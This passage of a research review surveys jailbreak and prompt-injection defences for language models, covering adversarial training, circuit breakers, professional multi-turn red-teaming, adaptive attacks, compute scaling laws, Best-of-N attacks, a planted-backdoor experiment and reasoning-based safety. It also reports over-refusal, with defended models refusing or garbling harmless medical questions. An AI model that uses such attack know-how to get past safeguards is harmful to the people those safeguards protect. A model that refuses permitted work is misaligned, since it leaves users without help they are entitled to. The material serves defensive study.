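Refusal training alone produced most of the improvement against GCG and many-shot prompts. Training against attacks on embeddings and activations helped most against PAIR, where refusal training alone had made the model slightly more vulnerable. Since this model trained on both kinds of attack, the table can't show how much the attacks on activations added. The model lost little usefulness. It still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, and its score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

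The method took about nine times as many passes as refusal training. On Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues counted over 700 times fewer passes than for R2D2 but measured only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, which is a better guide to what a developer would save. They also found jailbreaks for their model by hand, though this was relatively hard.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) develops a theory of why training on embeddings works. Its reason for using the method is still that searching for text attacks takes a lot of computation.

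Circuit breakers also work on a model's activations, but differently. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes training that changes how the model internally represents harmful content, so that a harmful answer breaks down partway through even if the attacker got it started. The developers reported high robustness, including against attackers who could alter the embeddings without limit.

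Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the embedding attack and succeeded on every request. This refuted the claim about embeddings, but it is weak evidence about people who can only type prompts, because an attacker with unlimited control over the embeddings can make almost any model produce almost anything. The same kind of attack also broke all of Xhonneux and colleagues' models.

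### Professional attackers in long conversations

Nearly all the automated attacks in these tests used a single message. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had professional red-teamers attack defended models. Most of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before release.

Human attackers targeted four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through an ordinary chat window, with no access to the weights and no limit on the number of turns. There were 240 HarmBench requests, and each attacker had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first attacker got only part of an answer, a second started afresh, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. An attempt counted only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o judged the answer harmful.

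| Defence | Any of six automated attacks | Professional attackers | Average time per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DeRTa, which trains refusal partway through an answer | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet, a commercial model with circuit breakers | 0% in its developers' tests | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

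The automated results did not reliably predict how well a defence would hold against people. Cygnet had looked stronger than the open circuit-breaker model in automated tests, but the professionals broke Cygnet more often. About 92% of their successful attacks took more than one turn, which suggests that the defences worked better against single messages than against conversations.

The average times leave out the failures, so they make circuit breakers look easier to beat than latent adversarial training. If every failure used one person's full 30 minutes, the attackers spent about 42 minutes per success on circuit breakers and 27 on latent adversarial training. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because more than one person worked on some requests.

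Li and colleagues warned against treating the table as a direct comparison of people and programs, since the people also had more turns and could change the model's randomness setting. A more serious problem is that they didn't test the professionals against an undefended Llama 3, so nobody can tell how much protection the defences added. One attacker found the model with latent adversarial training only marginally harder to break than the ordinary Llama 3, while another called it stronger than most models they had worked with.

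Several attackers also complained about over-refusal. The circuit-breaker model could start producing gibberish when a harmless question about medicine led it to mention disease. The model with latent adversarial training sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after it had refused a harmful one. That is hard to reconcile with its near-perfect score in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, but separate harmless requests wouldn't reveal a problem that builds up during a conversation. One attacker wrote that all of these models were too safe and that, as a user, they would look for an alternative.

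### "The Attacker Moves Second"

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published a larger test, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which they attacked 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each defence, they chose the automated method that seemed most likely to work, adapted it to that defence, and checked the successes by hand.

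| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra markings or reminders in the prompt | Above 95% |
| RPO | Optimised text added to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
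| MELON | Hidden second run of the model | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test question | Above 80% |

Only RPO and circuit breakers are mainly defences against jailbreaks. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection, so the study provides more evidence about that problem. The percentages aren't comparable across rows, because the researchers kept each defence's own test where they could. Data Sentinel's figure, for example, is how accurately the model carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's.

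The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and an automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries. At least one participant succeeded on every scenario, and the best individual who tried them all succeeded on 75%.

The results explain why so many defences had looked strong. Developers usually test a new defence on a static set of attacks that worked on earlier models. Suppose one in every 1,000 possible disguises for a harmful request works on a model, and a developer trains the model until a hundred published disguises all fail. If one in 1,000 still works, but not the same ones as before, the static test shows an attack success rate of zero, even though an attacker can find a new disguise as quickly as before.

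Some of the study's prompt injection measurements show this gap directly. The median in the last column covers only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Model | Static attack | Search, up to 800 queries | Median queries to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
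| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

GPT-5 Mini had a perfect score against the static attack without any added defence, yet the search broke it in three quarters of the scenarios. Training cut the static attack's success rate from 35% for the plain Llama model to 5% for MetaSecAlign. It helped much less against an attacker who could keep trying, raising the number of queries needed from 14 to 37.

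R2D2, continuous attacks and latent adversarial training weren't among the 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues criticised training on weak or precomputed attacks, but wrote that training gives meaningful robustness when it optimises new attacks as the model learns, which favours these three methods. They added that this robustness covers only the kinds of attack used in training, which fits R2D2's strength against suffixes and weakness against rewriting.

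### Budgets, small models and the value of a costlier attack

Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on compute, because they wanted to know whether attackers could break a defence, not how hard that was. In their view, a defence that a GPU cluster can break in a day doesn't offer real security. That is a sensible standard for a claim of near-perfect robustness, but someone defending these methods could object that the attackers' budgets were unrealistic, since a developer may only want to stop people with less time and money.

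The objection has some force for circuit breakers. The attack on them made at least 160 attempts per request while training its own attacking model, and a company might suspend an account long before that. The objection is much weaker for the prompt-injection defences, where the search often needed only a few dozen queries. Li and colleagues' professionals were expensive to hire, but they worked within a time limit that many malicious users could match. They also had to attempt 240 requests, while a real attacker might care about only one.

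It is fairer to object that the models were small. Xhonneux and colleagues trained no model above seven billion parameters because they lacked the compute, and Li and colleagues' defended models all had eight billion. A larger model might learn a more general rule from the same attacks. MetaSecAlign, which was trained on precomputed attacks, failed even with 70 billion parameters, but that doesn't show what a model of that size would gain from R2D2 or latent adversarial training.

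The best argument for the defences is deterrence. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that making an attack take more effort is worthwhile even if the attack still succeeds. For example, in the contest, 11.1% of submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without MELON, and 0.4% succeeded with it. At those rates, a typical participant would need about 250 attempts instead of nine. But the benefit depended on the model. On GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the success rate rose from 1.9% without MELON to 2.4% with it.

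To deter attackers, a defence has to make the easiest working attack harder. R2D2 made suffix attacks much harder, but rewriting attacks, which needed no access to the weights, still worked on most requests. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, the 2025 model with extra safety training, has a similar weakness. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that its training raised the compute needed to break half of the requests by 43% for rewriting attacks but by only 16% for template attacks, which needed less compute to begin with. The compute needed also varied up to fivefold between categories of harm within a single model, so an average increase can leave the easiest categories almost as easy to attack as before.

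## What adversarial training costs as models grow

The tests of adversarially trained chat models do not show whether larger models gain more from the same training. To study this question, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked and trained language models spanning three orders of magnitude in size, and counted the compute used by both attacker and defender. Their paper, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, was first released in 2024 and published at a machine learning conference in 2025.

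### Classifiers from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters

Howe and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia, a family of open models. The Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so they differ in little besides size. The team also tested models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, a more capable family trained on far more text.

The researchers turned most of these models into classifiers by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that chooses between two labels. They then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of a task. The six tasks were deciding whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, whether two passwords match, which of two words is longer, which of two conversations shows a more helpful assistant, and which shows a more harmless one. In a seventh test, they measured whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5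 refused harmful requests.

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it flips an answer that was correct before, so nobody has to judge whether it worked. Small models can also do classification tasks. The smallest Pythia model scored at least 86% on four of the six, whereas only the Qwen2.5 models with three billion parameters or more refused over 90% of plain harmful requests. A study of refusals alone would have had only three sizes of model that could do the task.

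All three attacks add a short suffix to the input. RandomToken tries ten random tokens at a time until one set works or the budget runs out. GCG optimises a ten-token suffix separately for each input. BEAST needs no gradients and builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step.

### Size without adversarial training

Before adversarial training, larger Pythia models often resisted GCG better, but not on every task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, larger models seemed to resist attacks better when classifying film reviews and judging harmlessness,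 but not when detecting spam.

On the refusal test, attack success fell steadily as the Qwen2.5 chat models grew. Howe and colleagues think this is because the models had been through safety training and because larger models learn more from each safety example. That is plausible, but they had no chat models without safety training for comparison.

### How attack success grows with compute

Attack compute had a much more regular effect than model size. Let $\rho$ be the attack success rate and $k$ the compute used for the attack. When Howe and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the odds of success against the logarithm of $k$, the points fell roughly on a straight line:

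$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}k+b$$

Raising 10 to the power of each side gives odds of $10^b k^a$, and solving for $\rho$ gives

$$\rho=\frac{10^b k^a}{1+10^b k^a}$$

When success is rare, the denominator is close to 1 and $\rho\approx 10^b k^a$, so the success rate grows as a power of compute. When success is almost certain, the failure rate is $1-\rho\approx 10^{-b}k^{-a}$, which shrinks as compute grows. The slope $a$ determines how fast the rate changes in both cases.

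Suppose an attack starts with a 1% success rate. The law then gives these results:

| Attack compute | Success if $a=1$ | Success if $a=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1% | 1% |
| 10 times | 9.2% | 3.1% |
| 100 times | 50% | 9.2% |
| 1,000 times | 91% | 24% |
| 10,000 times | 99% | 50% |

A low slope also makes other improvements in defence more valuable. If training divides the attacker's odds of success by ten without changing the slope $a$, the attacker needs $10^{1/a}$ times as much compute to make up for it, which is ten times as much if $a$ is 1 and a hundred times if $a$ is 0.5.

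To compare models of different sizes fairly, Howe and colleagues divided attack compute by the compute used to pretrain the same model. For Pythia, pretraining compute and the compute per attack step both grow in proportion to model size, so a given share of pretraining compute allows the same number of attack steps at every size. By this measure, $a$ was usually smaller for larger models.

There were exceptions. When BEAST attacked the spam classifiers, the slope $a$ was higher for larger models in both families. When GCG attacked the password and word-length classifiers, size hardly affected the slope. Larger Pythia models also took more attack steps to break, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers. Pythia allows a cleaner experiment, but Qwen2.5 is more like the models people use, and size helped Qwen2.5 less.

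In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran fitted a saturating exponential to attacks on chat models. This curve rises quickly and then levels off at a ceiling. It can look like Howe and colleagues' law over a limited range, but under their law the success rate approaches 100% as compute grows, while a saturating curve can level off well below that. Wang and colleagues also found that attacks that rewrite prompts use compute more efficiently than attacks based on optimisation, such as GCG. The compute needed for GCG may therefore overstate what a sensible attacker would need.

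### Five rounds of training

Howe and colleagues repeated the following steps in each round of adversarial training:

1. Attack 200 training examples using the current version of the model, and add the results to a pool.
2. Assemble 1,000 examples, of which at most 800 come from the pool and the rest are ordinary ones.
3. Train the model on them and save a copy for testing.

When the pool of attacks grew too large to use in full, the researchers favoured recent attacks and those that still caused a high loss. They also raised the number of GCG steps from 8 to 64 during training, because an attack of fixed strength almost stopped working in the later rounds.

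As with the chat models, most of the defender's effort goes into finding attacks. With 128 candidate suffixes per step, attacking 200 examples for 64 steps takes about 1.6 million runs of the model. The training that follows uses only 1,000 examples. The gap in FLOPs can be smaller than the gap in these counts, because the runs can share most of the computation on the unchanged part of the prompt.

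On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, even though the test attack ran for 128 steps, twice as many as the strongest attack used in training. More rounds brought attack success below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Chat models that other researchers trained against attacks often became less useful, but classification is a much easier task because the model only has to give the right label. Ordinary examples with known labels also made up at least a fifth of the classifiers' training data.

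Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given success rate. But they needed more FLOPs, because each example takes more computation on a larger model. A model ten times the size would save compute only if it needed less than a tenth as many examples, and the larger models didn't learn that much faster. Those that were more robust at the start remained so, but their advantage didn't grow.

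Adversarial training that used only 0.001% of pretraining compute reduced the success rate of a GCG attack on Pythia from about 50% of emails to less than 10%. The attack used 0.0001% of pretraining compute in both cases.

For the largest Pythia model, 0.001% of pretraining compute is about $2\times10^{17}$ FLOPs, or 35 minutes on a GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ FLOPs per second. The attack on a single email would take the same GPU about three and a half minutes. These are tiny amounts of compute for a commercial developer, so we can infer little from the experiment about what happens when a defender uses thousands of times more.

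### Attacks that the training had not covered

Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, the weaker of the two attacks. Training against RandomToken gave much less protection against GCG, and it helped small models more than large ones. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learned a simple rule about unexpected suffixes, which would have helped large models less because they were already harder to fool.

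Howe and colleagues also took models trained only on attacks at the end of the input and tested them on attacks placed earlier. When the adversarial tokens appeared 90% of the way through the text, large Pythia models kept most of their protection on spam. Smaller ones improved more slowly with training, and some stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model of any size was reliably protected. The team ran this last test with only one random seed because it took so much compute.

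Larger models generalised better from the same kind of training, which supports part of the original hope for scale. But they could handle only a small change in the attack. A real attacker can put text anywhere in a prompt and would choose the place where the defence is weakest.

### The offence-defence slope

To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues asked how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after each amount of adversarial training. They plotted the answers with both axes logarithmic, so a straight line with slope $s$ means that

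$$A\propto D^{s}$$

where $A$ is the attack compute per input and $D$ is the total compute used for adversarial training. At every Pythia size they studied on spam, the slope was below 1.

If the slope is 0.5 and the defender doubles their compute, $D$, the attacker needs $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.4, times as much compute to keep succeeding 2% of the time. An attacker who also doubles their compute will therefore succeed more than 2% of the time. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times as much compute as at the start, but the attacker needs only 32 times as much to maintain the 2% success rate. The slope was even worse for the defender when the test used a new kind of attack or put the suffix somewhere else.

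Defence can still be worthwhile when the slope is below 1. The attacker in this example has to work 32 times as hard. The defender also trains the model only once, while this attacker has to run a new search for every input. A universal jailbreak would remove that advantage, because the attacker could run one search and reuse the result.

### Why larger models might still favour the defender

Howe and colleagues thought defenders might win in the long run because the lines for larger models lay further up, where the attacker needs more compute, and further left, where the defender needs less. A defender who moves to a larger model while doing more adversarial training would shift to a better line instead of continuing along one with a poor slope.

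The argument is easier to follow with both sides' compute written as a share of pretraining compute $P$:

$$\frac{A}{P}=c\left(\frac{D}{P}\right)^{s}$$

The number $c$ sets the height of the line. Suppose that $s$ is 0.5 and that $c$ doubles whenever the model becomes ten times larger. If the defender uses ten times as much adversarial training on the same model, the attacker needs only 3.2 times as much compute. If the defender instead makes the model ten times larger and keeps $D/P$ fixed, $D$ and $P$ both rise tenfold, while $A$ rises twentyfold. The attacker's compute then grows faster than the defender's, even though the slope at each size is still 0.5. But the larger model also needs ten times as much pretraining, so this approach is worthwhile only for a developer who wanted the larger model anyway.

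Using shares matters in this comparison because in raw FLOPs the lines would move up with model size even if larger models were no better at learning from attacks. Suppose the number of attack steps needed to break a model depends only on the number of training rounds, in the same way at every size, and the slope is 0.5. Two models get the same total of adversarial-training FLOPs, but one is a hundred times larger. The larger model gets a hundredth as many rounds, so the attacker can break it in a tenth as many steps. But each step takes a hundred times the compute, so the attack needs ten times as many FLOPs overall, and the larger model looks better defended on a graph of raw FLOPs.

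### What a tenfold larger model needs

The published data can show whether larger models need a smaller share of compute. In October 2026, Canale reanalysed Howe and colleagues' results for eight sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale publicly registered the method and decision rule before looking at the outcomes, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

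The analysis measured the adversarial-training compute, including the search for attacks, that each spam classifier needed before GCG's success rate fell to 10% or less and stayed there at the next test. Accuracy on ordinary emails also had to stay within two percentage points of where it started. All 16 training runs, two at each size, reached the target. With $N$ for the number of parameters, the fitted law was

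$$D\propto N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. For a model ten times larger, this gives the following changes:

| | Change with a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|
| Attacked and ordinary examples needed | 0.38 times as many |
| Adversarial-training FLOPs | 4.0 times as many |
| Pretraining FLOPs | 10 times as many |
| Adversarial training as a share of pretraining | 0.40 times as large |

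Across the whole range of sizes, the share fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to 0.03%.

Canale described this as a case where scaling helps, while Howe and colleagues had called larger models less compute-efficient. Both are right because they used different measures. Howe and colleagues looked at total FLOPs, which rise with model size whenever the exponent is above 0. Canale looked at whether that total rises more slowly than pretraining compute, which it does whenever the exponent is below 1. A developer with a fixed budget for adversarial training would get a robust spam filter with the least compute by choosing a small model, while one who has already pretrained a large model would find the extra compute relatively minor.

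The estimate was fairly stable when Canale changed the details. Targets of 5% and 20% gave exponents of 0.58 and 0.47, and leaving out one model size at a time gave values from 0.55 to 0.66. The exponent was 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for passwords and 0.49 for word length, though the word-length estimate was too uncertain to judge under the registered rule.

A more serious problem is that the training recipe changed with size. To keep compute roughly similar, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for five, raising the strength of the attack more gradually for the small ones. Small models may therefore have spent many rounds on attacks too weak to teach them much. That would inflate the compute they appeared to need and make the exponent look lower than it is. The four smallest models did share a recipe, and their exponent was 0.25, but the interval,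 from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the change in recipe distorted the overall result.

The result also depends on which attack the models train on. When they trained against RandomToken instead of GCG, none of them ever got GCG's success rate down to 10%. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, so there is no exponent for the compute needed to reach 10%.

### What could break the trend

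If the exponent stayed at 0.60, a trillion-parameter model would need only about 0.003% of its pretraining compute to reach the same target. But that model would be almost 400 times the size of the largest one in the reanalysis, and there are reasons to expect the exponent to rise.

The total compute needed for defence may be a sum of parts that grow at different rates. Suppose that defending against suffixes initially takes 99 units of compute and grows with model size $N$ as $N^{0.6}$, while defending against some other attack initially takes 1 unit and grows as $N^{1.2}$. The other attack starts at 1% of the total, reaches half once the model is about 2,100 times larger, and makes up most of it beyond that size. Canale proved that for any sum of this kind, a power law fitted to small models underestimates the compute needed at larger sizes. The spam data did curve upwards in this way,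 though the curvature could be chance ($p=0.06$).

Canale saw a similar pattern in a separate experiment, which measured the compute needed to correct other faults in Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. One fault was choosing, in two-choice questions, answers that expressed a desire for power, wealth or survival. The compute needed to correct it grew as $N^{0.48}$ over the whole range of model sizes, but an exploratory fit put the exponent at 72 billion parameters at 0.99, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.33. If adversarial training behaves the same way, its share of pretraining compute will stop falling.

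In the same experiment, Canale planted a hidden behaviour in five models that a particular trigger in the prompt would set off. When the safety training included the trigger, between 128 and 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size, but without the trigger it survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The result is similar to the RandomToken one, although the planted behaviour isn't a jailbreak. In both cases, fixing a known weakness took little training at every size, and greater size did not reliably make up for not knowing about the weakness.

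The extrapolation is even less reliable for attack compute, which rises with model size because GCG runs the target model at every step. If the attacker reuses a suffix found on a small open model, as Zou and colleagues did, the search takes the same compute however large the target is. Role-play templates and persuasive conversations don't require a gradient search. Panfilov and colleagues' results also suggest that attackers will benefit from better models.

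Howe and colleagues suggested that replacing GCG with attacks on a model's embeddings or activations, which take less compute, might improve the slope. Cutting the compute for every round of training by the same factor would move the line to the left without changing its slope. The slope would improve only if the savings grew as training continued, and Howe and colleagues didn't test whether they do.

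The evidence that size helps defenders is limited to one family of classifiers and one kind of attack. In that setting, making a model robust took a smaller share of the compute that went into it as models grew. Nobody has published the same measurement for adversarially trained chat models over a comparable range of sizes, or against attackers who can switch methods.

### What repeated attempts buy

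Someone who attacks a commercial chatbot usually makes repeated attempts rather than running gradient steps, so the number of attempts is a more natural measure of their effort. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how success grows as an attacker keeps making random changes to a request, such as scrambling letters or switching capitals. They tried each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times and checked by hand the answers that a language model had flagged as harmful.

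On Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single plain request worked 0.6% of the time. When the attack retried requests with random changes, it succeeded on 41% of them within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. It succeeded on 52% of requests to the open model with circuit breakers, compared with 94% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size.

For most models, the results roughly followed

$$-\log(\text{success rate})=q\,n^{-r}$$

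where $n$ is the number of attempts. The left side is zero when every request succeeds. A curve through the two Claude results has $r$ at about 0.28, which means that each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the left side nearly in half.

Hughes and colleagues found that $r$ was similar for many models while $q$ varied a lot. With $r$ at 0.28, a defence that doubles $q$ forces the attacker to make about 12 times as many attempts ($2^{1/0.28}$) for the same success rate. This is a large gain for the defender as long as the attacker keeps using the same method. But when Hughes and colleagues combined random changes with a many-shot prompt, the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate against Claude fell from about 6,000 to 274. That is a reduction by a factor of about 22, which more than cancels the benefit of doubling $q$.

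The law also lets developers estimate the risk from a large attack without running it. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the attack's success rate after 10,000, and for text their predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. The predictions were consistently too low for models on which the attack's final success rate was high.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a similar law from differences between requests. They assumed that each request has its own fixed chance $p$ of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After $n$ attempts, the requests still unbroken are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/n$. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with chances that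 low is roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is one of the distribution's two parameters. The failure rate therefore falls as

$$1-\text{success rate}\approx K\,n^{-\alpha}$$

with $K$ a constant. When success is close to 100%, this is almost the same as Hughes and colleagues' formula, with $\alpha$ in place of $r$.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the 40% failure rate by $10^{-0.4}$, which reduces it to about 16%, so the attack should succeed on 84% of requests within 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to make this kind of prediction for 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

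*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after hundreds, in tests with up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests. The proposed explanation is that extremely resistant requests are rarer than a Beta distribution implies, so the last unbroken requests are broken sooner than a fixed power law predicts. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the paper's formula typically predicted the share of unbroken requests to within a factor of 1.2, compared with about 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' method.

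Most of these experiments added random noise to the model's embeddings instead of changing the text. The main automated judge was also poor. When people checked one model's answers, they found that only 14% of those the judge had flagged were harmful. The drift in the exponent also appeared with a stricter judge, so it probably isn't just a product of bad labels, but the exponent's measured values are rough estimates.

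Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that adding a prompt injection could turn slow polynomial growth in attack success into exponential growth. *Escaping Alignment* attributes the exponential stretch in its own data to the limited number of test requests. Once only the hardest request remains, the chance that $n$ attempts at it all fail is $(1-p)^n$, which always falls exponentially. The experiments in *Escaping Alignment* didn't include prompt injection, so this explanation doesn't rule out a real effect from it.

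For a developer, the direction of the error matters more than the exact formula. If the exponent rises with the number of attempts, a power law fitted to the first hundred attempts will overestimate how many requests stay safe after ten thousand.

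## Longer reasoning as another form of scale, from 2025

Reasoning models brought a new form of the hope that scale would stop jailbreaks. These models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI released two early ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers could now scale up inference-time compute instead of model size or adversarial training.

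### Teaching a model its safety rules

In earlier safety training, developers used written rules to label responses as good or bad. The model had to infer the rules from those labels, and it had to answer immediately. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes many jailbreaks to these two limits and describes a training method meant to remove both.

The developer starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training, adds the relevant safety rules to each prompt, and has the model reason about them before answering. This produces training examples without anyone having to write answers by hand. A second model, which is also given the rules, filters out the poor examples. The developer then deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the first model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the second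 model scores the first model's answers.

In OpenAI's main illustration, a user sends o1 a request in a simple letter-substitution code. The model decodes it in its chain of thought, which lets it compare the request with the rules and refuse. Attackers had earlier exploited the same decoding ability in GPT-4, which complied with about a third of encoded requests in 2023.

OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models both at refusing jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests. But o1 differed from those models in its training as well as its reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

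### More reasoning against stronger attacks

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of reasoning by running o1-preview and o1-mini at several levels of reasoning effort, with no adversarial training for the tasks in the study. In most experiments they also varied the attacker's resources, such as the length of a many-shot prompt or the number of attempts, and measured attack success at each combination of effort and resources.

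The simplest tasks were mathematics problems. The prompt told the model to ignore a marked passage, and the attacker controlled the text inside it. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In a more realistic task, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word.

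On the mathematics problems, attacks with longer many-shot prompts succeeded more often, but at any given prompt length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. On the web pages, more reasoning reduced attack success to zero in most settings. More reasoning also helped against attacks on the model's embeddings, although an attacker who could alter enough of them still often succeeded.

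The researchers also tested 35 published jailbreaks on 60 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. They scored the worst tenth of the responses to each request, and the scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning.

Forty human red-teamers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They looked for 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers tried each prompt at the other four levels.

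| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The red-teamers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, while the three middle levels barely differed. These averages are imprecise because each is based on 20 successes. If every attempt at a given level has the same independent chance of success, the average of 22.6 attempts has a standard error of about 5. More reasoning probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

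The results for prompts found at other reasoning levels may exaggerate the benefit of longer reasoning. The prompts tried at the lowest level had all succeeded when the model reasoned more, whereas those tried at the highest level had all succeeded when it reasoned less. The model may therefore have faced prompts that were harder to resist at the lowest level.

### Clear rules and contested ones

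The results were much worse when a program rewrote the harmful requests and learned from each refusal. The program kept succeeding within a few attempts, however much the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between OpenAI's policies and the automated judge. The program usually removed any sign of harmful intent, leaving a question that the policies might allow the model to answer, but the judge compared the answer with the original harmful request.

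In one pair of examples, a model refused to explain how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught, but gave a general account when asked how people had done this in the past. The judge marked the second answer as harmful, though Zaremba and colleagues saw nothing illegal in it.

They compared the model to a judge. More time to think can help a judge apply the law correctly, but it doesn't close loopholes in the law. In the mathematics tasks, the prompt stated the rule and each problem had one right answer, so a model that applied the rule perfectly would be safe.

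A simple formula captures the difference. Let $g$ be the share of harmful requests that an attacker can reword into a permitted question and still get a useful answer. For the rest, let $e(c)$ be the chance that the model misapplies its rules when it uses reasoning compute $c$. Then

$$\text{attack success}=g+(1-g)\,e(c)$$

More reasoning can reduce $e(c)$, but attack success can't fall below $g$. In the mathematics tasks $g$ is zero, but it may be large for information with both legitimate and harmful uses. In that case, a developer can reduce $g$ only by writing stricter rules, which will block more legitimate questions.

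The problem therefore isn't entirely due to the judge. If a permitted answer really helps with the original harmful purpose, the attacker has succeeded even though the model followed its rules.

Some mathematics tasks were another exception. Attack success rose at first as the model reasoned more, because the attacker wanted it to output seven times the correct answer, and it had to solve the problem first. Another attack made o1-mini reason less and fail more often, though it was less effective on o1-preview. A developer could at least watch for unusually short reasoning.

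At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues thought the model was getting stuck in unproductive loops. Another possibility is that difficult cases cause both long reasoning and failure.

### When attackers can see or steer the reasoning

OpenAI hides the full chain of thought from users, but many open models show it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the reasoning at between 100 and 16,000 tokens by cutting it off at the limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early.

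The results resembled OpenAI's when judged by final answers alone. QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, ignored about 35% of injected instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Its success rate at protecting a secret in its instructions rose from around 60% to 80%. In both tests, the developer's instructions gave the model a clear rule to apply. More reasoning made little difference on plain harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length.

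The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever the chain of thought contained the harmful or secret content, whatever the final answer. On prompt injection, one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model went from about 90% robust with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. On harmful requests, robustness fell by 20 to 40% across the models.

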